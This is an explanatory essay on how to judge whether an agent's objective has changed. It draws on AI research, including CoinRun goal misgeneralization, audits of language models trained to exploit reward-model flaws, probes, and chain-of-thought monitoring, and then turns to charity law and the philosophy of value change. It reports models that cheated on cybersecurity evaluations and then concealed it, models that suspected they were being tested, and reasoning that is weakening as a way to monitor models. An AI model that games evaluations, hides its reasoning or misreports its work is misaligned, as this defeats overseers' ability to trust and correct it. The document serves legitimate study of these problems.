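Small differences in training produced a different objective. When 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went for a coin anywhere in the level.

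Later work also showed why counting the coins an agent collects isn't enough to identify its objective. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right got the displaced coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes run into one, and the 3.63-point difference may show only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same work describes a second agent that kept learning in the test levels without any information about rewards. It turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

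### A planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a language model on purpose, whereas nobody had intended the CoinRun agent to go right. They then asked teams who didn't know the objective to find it. The objective was to get high scores from the *reward model*, a program that rates a language model's answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and a model with this objective will exploit them even when its users get worse answers as a result.

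The language model learned about a number of such flaws, and the researchers then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit the flaws they had left out of this training as well.

These held-out behaviours are better evidence for a wider objective than a list of quirks would be. Suppose an observer has found ten odd habits in a model's answers. "It has these ten habits" fits them as well as "it wants to please the reward model" does, but gives us no reason to expect an eleventh. Now suppose there are three more flaws that training never touched. Say that a model with only the ten habits has a 1/20 chance of exploiting each of them, and a model that wants to please has a 1/2 chance. If the model exploits all three, and we treat them as independent, the wider objective made this

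(1/2)³ ÷ (1/20)³ = 1,000

times as probable as the list did. The numbers are invented, but the advantage is real, because the observer can add the three new habits to his list only after he has seen them.

The held-out behaviours don't show exactly what the wider objective is. The model might have been imitating what it had read about such models, without trying to satisfy the reward model's preferences. This is plausible because *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave models hidden behaviours by training them on documents that described those behaviours. One could test for imitation by convincing the model that the reward model's preferences had changed. A model trying to satisfy those preferences should then change its behaviour, while an imitator would have less reason to.

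Three of the four teams found the planted objective. Such contests are hard to repeat, because people can't search for a secret they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, each instilled in four ways, and had an AI program search for them. The program could talk to a model and use one other tool, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

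It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with conversation alone. The best tool, which wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to investigate, and slightly lowered it on the hardest.

One of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Like a conditional objective, this behaviour appears only when its condition holds, and the investigator rarely found it through conversation. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

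The researchers had planted a narrow habit in another model, which made it increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries describing exactly that, but it mistook the enthusiasm for sycophancy and concluded that the model had a familiar, much wider aim of pleasing the user.

### Scoring a candidate objective

An investigator who has several candidates needs a way to compare them. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* depends on how well a candidate predicts what the agent does. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. We assume that it wants the cheese and gets it that often, and that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. This predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of the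 mouse's moves is then

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Someone who gave each direction a probability of 1/2 would get ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

The score doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants the cheese from one that hates it and keeps failing to avoid it, unless we add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with simplicity.

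Narrow objectives also tend to score higher. Suppose the collector can choose stamps, coins, medals or seashells each year. Guessing at random gives each choice a log probability of ln ¼ = −1.39. "She wants stamps or coins" predicts each of her actual choices with probability ½, so it scores ln ½ − ln ¼ = 0.69 per choice. "Stamps until the end of year three, then coins" predicts each choice with certainty and scores 1.39, as does a change of objective from stamps to coins.

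This preference can lead to the wrong answer. In one experiment, researchers enlarged an agent's goal region from one square to four. As the goal became easier to reach, the agent's score for it fell, but the score stayed high when the method could search for whatever objective scored best. The agent's policy was the best one for the whole region, but because the agent always went to the nearest squares, it looked as if those were its only goal.

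The result also depends on what the candidate objectives are allowed to include. Researchers can exclude lookup objectives by scoring only effects on the world, such as where the mouse ends up, and not the agent's own actions. Even then, the score covers only situations in which the agent has been run. In the CoinRun training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same event, so both objectives would have scored the same.

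Langosco and colleagues used a related method to estimate whether a program in a small maze was an agent pursuing a goal or a device following a routine. One program pursued the wrong goal and kept going to the square where the goal used to be, but the method still gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and the method gave a probability of 0.07 that it was an agent.

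We can go beyond the situations an agent has already met by changing what its actions lead to. Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test of whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. Suppose we rearrange the corridor so that running left leads to the cheese on the right. A mouse that wants cheese should learn to run left, but one that just likes running right should not. The test gives a yes or no instead of a score. Somebody first has to decide which parts of the model describe how the system works and which describe what happens to it.

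### Reading what a model is about to do

A *probe* is a small program that researchers train to recover a piece of information from a network's internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes on a language model that had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time.

When the researchers put a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. It may have had a wider objective that included keys, or its only objective may have been to reach the goal, and it treated the key as useful for getting there. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with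 progress in games, which fits either explanation.

Probes can help to separate unusual objectives from mistaken beliefs. In the ordinary grids without keys, the researchers trained a probe to tell from the model's activity what was on each square. This produced a rough map of the grid as the model seemed to represent it, with about 70 percent of the squares correct. They then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against this map. On average, 57.9 percent of those moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Many of the model's failures therefore look like attempts to reach the goal based on mistaken beliefs about where things were.

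That figure probably overstates how well the map explains the agent's mistakes. Two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistakes will fit even a poor map by chance. A probe can also recover information that the network doesn't use. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read it, the model's moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once.

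Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found a clearer causal link. They gave a language model lists of small programming tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and had it write code for them in order. They found 122 *attention heads*, components that gather information from earlier text, whose output indicated which task came next. To read this output, they fed it into a separate run of the same model, which had no other information about the task, and asked what operation was under way. The model's answer was right about 60 percent of the time when the output came from the end of the preceding line of code, and over 90 percent when it came from the indentation of the new line, before the code for the task had begun.

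The researchers then transplanted the output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program. The model wrote C++ code for the same task in up to 96 percent of cases. So they could identify what the model was about to do before it did it, and change what it did by changing its internal state, neither of which is possible with only the finished code.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads its instructions, compares them with the code so far and works out what is left, so it doesn't seem to keep its aim in mind as a person might. They tested this by making a larger set of 250 heads read a different list of tasks when the model was about to start its next task. About 94 percent of the time, the model wrote code for the next task on the other list.

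When the list changed, the model's immediate aim changed too, perhaps from counting words to finding palindromes. But if the proposal is right, the same process selected both aims, and "do whatever on the list is still undone" describes that process. Inside the system, the same heads do the same work with either list, which supports this wider objective. Retraining the model to ignore lists, by contrast, would alter the process itself. The evidence is incomplete, though. When the researchers transplanted only the model's record of its progress, the predicted task followed about 57 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for randomly chosen heads.

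### Which cheese does the mouse want?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that neither a system's behaviour nor its internals can establish objectively what it is aiming at. If we describe a goal by a list of conditions, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, we need a way to tell whether an agent has that goal or the same goal with one more condition, *pₙ*₊₁. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece. It may want to eat the cheese now, be just as happy to claim it and eat it later, or only want to stop being hungry. A tennis player who wins may have wanted simply to win, or to win by a certain margin.

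Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help identify its goal, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They add that a goal may depend partly on the outside world. A mouse might search for cheese while aware only of looking for something yellow, just as an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the researcher's model of it, and recommend studying agents in realistic simulations instead.

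The experiment with the networks doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The probes failed to read the task from the raw weights, but as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, this may be a limitation of those probes. Anyone could tell the two groups of networks apart by giving them a few examples to classify. The probes that worked on language models read the activity of a running network rather than its weights.

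The point about the outside world seems right, but we can change that world. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, 89 percent of the time excluding runs where the red line was in its way. So it was looking for something yellow more than for a line.

The best reply to the main objection is similar: we can't test a goal against every more finely specified goal at once, but we can test any two that would lead the agent to act differently somewhere. "Go right" and "go to the wall" looked like the same goal until the wall became permeable. We also learned something from the transplants into C++ about how finely to specify a goal. If the heads had carried "write this line of Python", they would have been no use in C++, and if they had carried only "finish the list", they wouldn't have picked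 out a particular task.

No number of tests will completely specify an objective, because there is always another condition to add. But suppose that a mouse would treat cheddar and brie alike in every situation, and that nothing inside it responds to the difference. Then "it wants cheddar" adds nothing to "it wants cheese", and we haven't missed anything by stopping at "cheese". Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using such measures as heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

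The objection is a bigger problem for claims that a goal changed than for most other claims about goals. Suppose a mouse that used to run to cheese now runs to olives. To say that its goal changed, we don't need to know which cheeses it liked, since no cheese is an olive, but we do need to rule out that its goal was "cheese or olives" all along. For that, we would have to know how it would have responded to olives before the apparent change, and it may now be too late to test this.

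Researchers can save a copy of a program at each stage, so they can still test an old version after the program's behaviour has changed. Imagine a program that collected stamps for three years and then coins. We could restore the version from year two and tell it that year four has begun. If it switches to coins, it had a conditional objective. If it keeps collecting stamps while the current version collects coins in the same situation, something in the program has changed. We would still have to check whether the two versions differ in their objectives or in their beliefs, and the probes might help with that.

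The old copy also has to accept that year four has begun, since it might go on buying stamps only because it didn't believe the date. Language models often suspect that they are being tested. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, OpenAI found that six of its models wrote down this suspicion in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real-use sessions it examined.

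### Reasoning written before the act

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Like the collector's letter from her first year, this reasoning comes from the agent itself and precedes the conduct. If a model writes that it can't solve a problem and will look up the answer instead, we don't have to infer its aim from what it does next. But both the letter and the reasoning may give only a stated objective.

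A model's written reasoning often leaves out things that matter. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Exame, researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, one model mentioned it 25 percent of the time and the other 39 percent. But an explanation can leave out the hint without giving false reasons. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

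A model's written reasoning can also be missing where an observer needs it. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five cheated. Models control how much they write about each step, and some wrote almost nothing about the steps where they cheated. When the researchers asked afterwards, fewer than half of the models' answers both named the cheating and called it wrong.

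Reading a model's complete reasoning may even mislead a monitor. In a simulation that Exame reports, one model checked records of another model's actions and missed 19 percent of the violations. When it could also read the other model's complete reasoning, it missed 51 percent. The published account doesn't explain why, and in other studies, reading the reasoning helped reveal problems that the actions alone did not.

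This kind of evidence is also becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests of new models that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes. Developers may train a model under pressure from a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally let the reasoning affect the model's grade. Models may also come to reason without writing anything down. Since the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, training that rewards only the answer can also alter the reasoning.

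A model's written statement that it intends to turn to coins in year four is still useful evidence of a conditional objective, although models sometimes make false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that when they altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have. An observer who thinks the objective changed usually has to rely on the absence of such statements. If nothing the model wrote in its first three years mentions coins, he infers that it had no plan to collect them. The less a model writes down about what guides it, the weaker that inference is.

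## How do courts and organisations decide whether a purpose has changed?

Organisations and charitable donors often write down what guides them, a charity in its charter and a donor in a will. Both documents are written before the conduct in dispute, like the collector's letter from her first year. But the people who run a charity may not pursue the purpose in its charter, and a donor may not have specified what to do if the purpose in the will becomes impossible.

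The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished two kinds of goal in a 1961 paper on complex organisations. An organisation's *official goals* are the purposes in its charter, annual reports and public statements. Its *operative goals* are the ends that its actual policies pursue. Perrow called official goals "purposely vague and general", a description that Kerr (1975) quotes in a paper on reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour. Kerr's example of an official goal is that all Americans are entitled to health care. Few people object to this goal because it leaves out where the money will come from, and more people oppose an operative goal that includes that detail.

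A vague official goal can serve as the wider objective behind very different decisions. If a hospital's charter says "to serve the health of the community", its managers can close the maternity ward and open a heart clinic without departing from it. Judged by their charters, hardly any hospitals would ever change their objective. Perrow instead inferred goals from operating policies. But if the heart clinic is our only evidence that the managers now want a reputation for heart surgery, it would be circular to explain the clinic by that goal.

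Perrow had a partial answer to this. Every organisation has to raise capital, win acceptance, find skilled people and coordinate their work. Which task matters most depends on the organisation's technology and how far it has grown, and the people who handle that task tend to gain power and set the operative goals. In a hospital, the trustees may dominate while money is the main difficulty, and the doctors may take over once their skills matter most. An observer can find out who holds power without looking at the heart clinic, so if the doctors took control the year before it opened, that is independent evidence that the operative goal changed. It shows only roughly what the new goal is, since doctors in power could want many things.

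### After polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938. Infantile paralysis is an old name for polio. In the National Archives' *Transcript of Statement on the New National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis* (1937), Roosevelt wrote that more lives would be ruined unless "this disease" was brought under control. The foundation raised most of its money from small gifts through the March of Dimes campaign, and it paid for Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in April 1955. In July 1958 the foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, removed "Infantile Paralysis" from its name and announced that it would also work on arthritis, birth defects and other conditions. By 1965 it was concentrating on birth defects.

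The foundation's leaders and supporters offered at least two wider objectives that covered both the old work and the new. O'Connor said in 1958 that the foundation would be a force "flexible enough to meet new health problems as they arise", which would also have covered alcoholism or old age. A later appeal, printed in a newspaper as *A Means to an End*, used a more specific slogan, *Prevent Crippling Diseases*, which fits polio, arthritis and birth defects. But this objective seems to have come after the foundation chose to work on arthritis and birth defects. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that when O'Connor announced the success of the vaccine, he said that the foundation was considering a move into mental health. If she was right, the foundation was not yet choosing its new work by whether it would prevent crippling diseases.

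Better evidence comes from before the turn. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how, in 1951, when Salk began work on the vaccine, O'Connor started planning for the end of polio. He compared himself to the head of General Motors, whose car was about to become obsolete, and asked a colleague, Melvin Glasser, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In 1954 Gallup polled 2,000 people for the foundation, and researchers at Columbia interviewed 234 leaders of its local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. Glasser used the results to write 28 criteria for a new programme. He then identified 16 urgent health problems and later cut them to a shortlist of four.

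O'Connor, Glasser and two colleagues chose arthritis and birth defects at a meeting in the Bahamas in November 1956. They rejected geriatrics partly because they thought it wouldn't interest the chapters, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little to do. Arthritis and birth defects, like polio, affected children and called for rehabilitation, and the foundation's virus research might help with arthritis.

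These plans are evidence that the foundation had a conditional objective, "polio until we beat it, and then another health problem", but only from about 1951. Roosevelt's statement is about polio, and the planning began when a vaccine was in sight. If the foundation's objective was whatever its leaders were aiming for, it probably widened years before the public saw any difference. But O'Connor may have assumed from the start that he would carry on after polio, and had no reason to mention it.

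The criteria also suggest what the leaders wanted to preserve. Several concerned the foundation's strengths, such as collecting small gifts from people all over the country. O'Connor said that it would be "a criminal disservice to the American people" to break up an organisation with such talent and popularity. The leaders' wider objective could therefore be described as keeping a useful organisation in use. That explains why they looked for a new disease, but it would explain a turn to geriatrics equally well, had the chapters liked the idea.

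The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation before it announced its new aims. In *The Volunteers* (1957), he used the phrase "succession of goals" for what happens when an organisation achieves one goal and takes up another. Predicting a succession of goals amounts to predicting that the organisation will survive. The prediction doesn't specify a wider objective, because it gives no way to tell which new goals would continue the old work. It would have been just as correct if the foundation had taken up mental health. If anything, the word "succession" suggests that the objective changes.

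Sills was not a complete outsider either. His book was a report of Columbia's Bureau of Applied Social Research, which the foundation had enlisted to help plan its future, and the leaders had already met in the Bahamas by the time the book came out. Glasser's list of criteria is the better candidate for an objective specified in advance, because he wrote it before the choice and it excluded some of the options.

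Many donors and volunteers seem to have had a narrower aim than the leaders. Contributions peaked at over $64 million in 1954, fell sharply once the vaccine had succeeded and kept falling for ten years. The fall began three years before O'Connor announced the new programme, so it can't have been only a protest against the move to arthritis and birth defects. People had given money to defeat polio and thought the job was done. Many chapters still saw themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and more volunteers than expected left when headquarters stopped paying for polio patients' care and merged chapters to save money. Whether the foundation's objective changed therefore depends partly on whose aims we count as its own.

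### When the donor is dead

A living donor who dislikes the new purpose can stop giving. If a donor has died and the purpose in her will has become impossible, a court has to decide what she wanted. Her relatives may argue that she cared only about that purpose, and if the court agrees, they will often inherit the money. A charity may argue that she had a wider purpose, which it could serve.

Courts in England and the United States settle such disputes with a doctrine called *cy-près*, from a Norman French phrase for "as near as possible". The New York Community Trust (2024) traces it to the Reformation, when hundreds of trusts for saying Catholic masses became illegal. In the doctrine's classic form, the court asks whether the donor had a *general charitable intent*, wider than the purpose that failed. If so, the court redirects the gift to a purpose as close as possible to the original;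 otherwise the gift fails.

The English Crown once had a power to redirect some gifts without considering what the donor wanted. *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux* (Lopez, 2009) describes *Da Costa v De Pas* (1754), in which a Jewish donor left £1,200 for a room where Jews could study their religion. The law did not allow this, so the Crown gave the money to a hospital to support a preacher and teach children Christianity. Both uses could be called "religious education", but the donor is very unlikely to have agreed to the second.

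When judges used their own power, they had to stay close to the donor's wishes. In *Moggridge v Thackwell*, decided at the start of the nineteenth century, a woman had left the rest of her estate to James Vaston to give to charity as he saw fit, and recommended poor clergymen with large families. Vaston died before she did. Lord Eldon decided that the gift was still valid because Vaston had been only the means of carrying it out, and the woman was "saturated and satiated with the idea of charity".

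A court can ask what the donor would have done when faced with a choice she never had to make. In *In the Matter of the Richard E. Howard Trust* (2025), the Massachusetts Appeals Court repeated a test from earlier cases, which is whether the donor cared so much more about the object of her gift than about the mechanism that she would have changed the mechanism to save the object. This resembles asking what the collector would have done if a dealer had offered her a coin in year two, except that nobody can now put the choice to the donor.

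### A soup kitchen and a seminary

In *Biscoe v Jackson* (1887), a testator told his trustees to set money aside for a soup kitchen and cottage hospital in the London parish of Shoreditch. They could not get land for it without breaking the Mortmain Acts, which restricted gifts of land to charity. In a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, Mr Justice Kay distinguished a general intention to benefit a group of people from the particular way the testator planned to do it. He found that this testator had a general intention to help the poor of Shoreditch and had chosen the soup kitchen and hospital as the means, so the money could be used to help them in another way.

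In *Re Rymer* (1895), a testator had left £5,000 to the rector of a named seminary for training priests. The seminary closed before he died, and its students moved to another one. The court decided that he had wanted to benefit that particular seminary, so the gift failed. Had it decided that he wanted to train priests, it could have given the money to the seminary that took the students. Martin, in *The Construction of Charitable Gifts*, treats this as the standard example of a gift for which the named body is essential.

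It is hard to see why helping the poor was the real purpose in one case but training priests was not in the other. One difference is that the seminary had existed and the testator had chosen it, whereas nobody had yet built the hospital in Shoreditch. An English judge, Sir Robert Megarry, later said that it was very difficult to find a general intention when a testator had carefully identified a particular institution that then closed before the testator's death. That seems a sensible rough guide, though a careful donor may also identify an institution because she thinks it is the best means to a wider end.

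Judges have also looked at whether the will says where the money should go if the purpose fails. In *Randell, In re; Randell v Dixon* (1888), a woman left £14,000 to support the clergyman of a certain church for as long as he let people sit there free of charge. If anyone ever had to pay for a seat, the money was to return to the rest of her estate rather than go to another charity. Her will came close to stating a conditional objective, and the court found no general charitable intention.

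Judges also consider which details the donor seems to have cared about most. A Massachusetts woman left her house to be used as a home for old people, but it was too small and there was too little money to run it. In 1913 the court decided that she had cared more about providing the home than about using her house for it. By contrast, in *Teele v. Bishop of Derry* (1897), the testator had wanted a chapel in a particular town in Ireland, and the court found no wider intention to support his religion.

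A court's decision may depend heavily on small facts, as the Howard case shows. Richard Howard, a painter, left up to $50,000 for a room to display his paintings and the archives of a theatre on Cape Cod. The charity he named later transferred the building to another charity, which asked the court to give it the money instead. The Massachusetts Appeals Court noted several facts that might suggest he cared about the original charity in particular. He had named it to receive any gift that failed, and his first trustee was reportedly a friend on the theatre's board. But the court sent the case back without deciding what he had wanted, partly because nobody had shown that the two charities couldn't build the room together.

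### What he did intend and what he would have intended

Wilde (2025), in *Property not required for its trust purpose*, argues that judges rarely find a wider purpose in the way they describe. On the usual account, from *Re Wilson* (1913), they interpret the will and find that the gift is really for a general purpose, and that the particular purpose is a preferred way of carrying it out. Wilde takes this to mean that the will in effect says "my specified purpose or, if necessary, some other similar purpose". But then a court that chooses a similar purpose is following the will, and needs no doctrine allowing it to depart from the will. Wilde also points out that the wills in these cases never say anything like this.

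Another account places the general objective in the donor's thinking instead of the wording. A donor might first decide to give to medical charities and then choose a particular hospital, so that her first decision still stands when the hospital closes. Some donors surely do think this way, but others give to a hospital because it treated them well or asked for a donation, and never think about medical charities in general. One judge compared the search for a general charitable purpose to following a will-o'-the-wisp. Wilde observes that there is hardly ever enough evidence to tell which kind of donor someone was, and that judges end up relying on tenuous clues.

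Wilde's explanation uses a distinction that Lord Neuberger drew in a 2007 case about a shared home. A court *infers* an intention when it concludes from what people said and did that they actually had it. It *imputes* an intention when it concludes what they would have intended, even though they may never have thought about it. Wilde thinks judges in charity cases claim to infer intentions but actually impute them.

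Even if a court correctly decides what a donor would have wanted, it has not shown that her original objective was the wider one. Suppose two women leave money to the same hospital in the same words. Anne had decided to help the sick and then looked for a good hospital. Beth was grateful to the hospital for treating her and thought no further. The hospital closes, and each has a nephew who would inherit if the gift failed. Suppose also that both women, if asked, would have preferred another hospital to the nephew. A judge who imputes that wish to them is right about both, but one who infers that both had a wider purpose all along is right only about Anne, because Beth would have formed the wish only when asked.

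### Presuming a wider purpose

The Uniform Trust Code is a model law for American states, published in 2000. Under section 413, if a particular charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful, the trust does not fail and the property does not go back to the donor or her heirs. A court may redirect the property in a way consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. The section doesn't mention general charitable intent. The drafters explain in their official comment, reprinted by the Kansas Judicial Council, that courts should now presume it.

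Their two reasons were that the donor would prefer another charitable use in the great majority of cases, and that courts could usually find a general purpose anyway, however vaguely the donor had expressed it. Lopez explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof. Someone who wanted to redirect the money used to have to show that the donor's purpose was wide, and now anyone who objects has to show that it was narrow. *Beyond Donor Intent* adds that the presumption saves courts from investigating the donor's history and may discourage lawsuits.

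A presumption can be a good rule even if it reveals nothing about a particular donor. Suppose 90 of every 100 donors would have preferred another charity to their heirs, with no evidence about which 90. A court that returns the money unless someone proves a wider purpose will disappoint 90 donors, while one that presumes a wider purpose will disappoint only 10. These numbers are invented, and the official comment offers none. A survey could test the drafters' claim about what donors usually prefer, but it couldn't establish whether Beth had any purpose beyond the hospital that treated her.

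The rules also vary by state, so two donors with the same intentions and identical wills could be found to have a wider purpose in one state but not in another. Massachusetts has had a similar presumption since 1974, and in 1947 Pennsylvania required its courts to redirect failed gifts whether the donor's intent was general or specific. The committee that adapted the code for Kansas removed section 413 and kept the state's existing law, which requires the donor to have "manifested a general intention" to give to charity. A ruling published by the New York Courts in 2024 also requires a general intent.

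In England, timing can make a similar difference. If the purpose has failed by the time the gift takes effect, the court looks for a general charitable intent, but if it fails later, the court redirects the money without looking for one. The court may therefore treat a gift to a hospital differently depending on whether the hospital closes a week before the donor dies or a week after, even though what she wanted when she signed her will was the same.

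Lawyers can argue for opposite presumptions about donors' intent for similar practical reasons. Wilde suggests that English courts should presume a general charitable intent, as they already presume something similar for gifts to individuals. In one such case, a man left money to train his daughter "up to university grade", and she was entitled to all of it although she had finished university years before. Wilde thinks a clear starting point would reduce litigation. Lopez wants American courts to presume that donors had only the specific purpose they stated, partly to protect donors' wishes from the growing power of courts, but also to save litigation costs. Either presumption might well save money if it is clear, so the saving is not evidence of what donors want.

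Section 413 can override even a purpose that the donor stated. Suppose her will says that if the hospital ever closes, the money must go to her family, which leaves no doubt about how far her charitable purpose extended. If the hospital closes more than 21 years after she set up the trust, and she is no longer alive to take the money back, a court may still give it to another charity. The drafters chose this rule because such clauses can complicate the ownership of property long after everyone has forgotten them.

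## Can a person change an ultimate aim for a reason?

A court can credit a dead donor with a wider purpose she never had, but when a living person changes course after careful thought, it can seem that they must have had a wider purpose all along. Suppose the student who dropped law for music can give a good reason for the switch. The reason presumably appeals to something the student already cared about, such as having an audience. In that case, music serves that older concern, and the student's ultimate aim hasn't changed. Without such a concern, it is hard to see how the change could have been reasonable.

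### Entailed or accidental

Agnes Callard, in *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), turns this difficulty into a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument against moral responsibility. As Klemick explains in *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Strawson starts from the premise that you do what you do because of the way you are, and argues that you can't control the way you are. Callard asks instead whether a person can give herself a new value. Valuing opera, in her sense, involves believing that it is good, caring about it, seeing reasons to go and hear it, and approving of one's own enthusiasm.

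The dilemma is that a person's new values either follow from her old ones or they don't. If they follow, she has only worked out the consequences of what she already valued, and her fundamental values haven't changed. If they don't follow, they came to her by accident or through outside influence, so her values have changed but she didn't change them herself.

In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), Callard describes visiting relatives in Hungary when she was a vegetarian and repeatedly refusing the meat they had cooked. She decided that a good guest would eat it, and even tried to enjoy it. She made this seemingly large change because she already valued hospitality. Discovering that her two values conflicted can't by itself explain the change, since she could have given up hospitality instead. If she cared more about hospitality, she was still working out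 the consequences of her old values. If she cared about both equally and just picked one, the choice was arbitrary.

We can then ask how she came to value hospitality, and the dilemma returns. Callard thinks this regress is vicious, because each step takes us back to a younger self who was less able to create anything. This matters a great deal to whether people make themselves who they are, but less to whether an objective changed, since an aim that someone picked up by accident in childhood can still change later.

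A person can't acquire a value just by judging that she ought to have it. A feminist may conclude that, given everything else she values, she ought to care about a certain kind of activism, and still not care about it.

### Reasoning only about means

Followers of David Hume can accept the dilemma. In their view, we can reason our way to new derived preferences by working out how to get what we want. A fundamental preference, which rests on no other, may also change, but never through reasoning. Garver, in a review of Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, lists some maxims behind this view, such as that we deliberate only about means and that reason is the slave of the passions. According to a review of Callard's book in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, philosophers of action have often pictured deliberation similarly, as combining the attitudes a person already has and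 drawing out what they entail.

Humeans will therefore look for an older aim behind any reasoned change, much as Stigler and Becker did when they gave their listener a lifelong want for music appreciation. Callard admits that an opponent can reinterpret many of her examples this way or another. As a student she set out to become a classicist, although she couldn't say exactly what she hoped to gain. Her opponent can say that she already had some appreciation of classics, and that this explains her pursuit of it. If she replies that this appreciation was too slight to explain it, her opponent can say that the change was something that happened to her. Callard thinks that a liberal arts education is much harder to reinterpret. Students can't just be serving values they already have, because they go to college partly to learn what to want. They aren't passive either, since nobody else can do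 this learning for them.

A stubborn opponent could still say that the students arrived with some interest in what they went on to value, or that their teachers changed them. Together, these two replies cover every possible case. If "reasoned" just means "derived from an earlier aim", then all reasoned change is derived, but we learn nothing about Callard. This resembles the egoist's claim that everyone does what they most want. To make a claim about her, a Humean has to name the earlier aim and accept what follows from it. If she learned Greek to impress people, for example, she should have lost interest when nobody was impressed.

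A very general aim doesn't explain why someone makes a particular choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul has suggested that it may be rational to make a life-changing choice if you want to acquire new preferences. Callard objects that this desire would give a woman as much reason to move to Brazil as to have a child, so it doesn't explain why she chose to have a child.

### Owen Wingrave and the army

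The philosopher Bernard Williams gives deliberation a larger role. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve a motive in what he calls their *subjective motivational set*. Besides desires, this set can contain loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value things, none of which has to be selfish.

Williams allows that deliberation can change a person's set of motivations, as well as find means to satisfy it. Someone may work out how to fit two aims together, or decide which matters more. They may also imagine in more detail what something would be like, and lose their desire for it or form a new one.

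But if the set can contain so much, and imagination can add to it, we could perhaps stretch it to fit any outcome. Williams describes a man who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in his health. We may still be tempted to say that he has a reason to take it, because we think that at some level he must want to be well. If we would think so whatever he said or did, we have added the desire to his set only to get the answer we wanted.

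Williams replies that sound deliberation must be able to lead from a person's current set of motivations to the action. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no deliberation could take him from what he cares about to joining up, then on Williams's view he has no reason to join, even if his family think he does.

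Suppose the family's speech is so moving that Owen comes to want to enlist and to believe that family honour is a reason to do so. He has a new motive, but he didn't reach it by deliberating from his old ones, so his enlisting doesn't show that he had a reason to enlist all along. To claim that someone had such a reason, an observer must show how deliberation from the person's old motives leads to the new one, as well as what the person ended up wanting.

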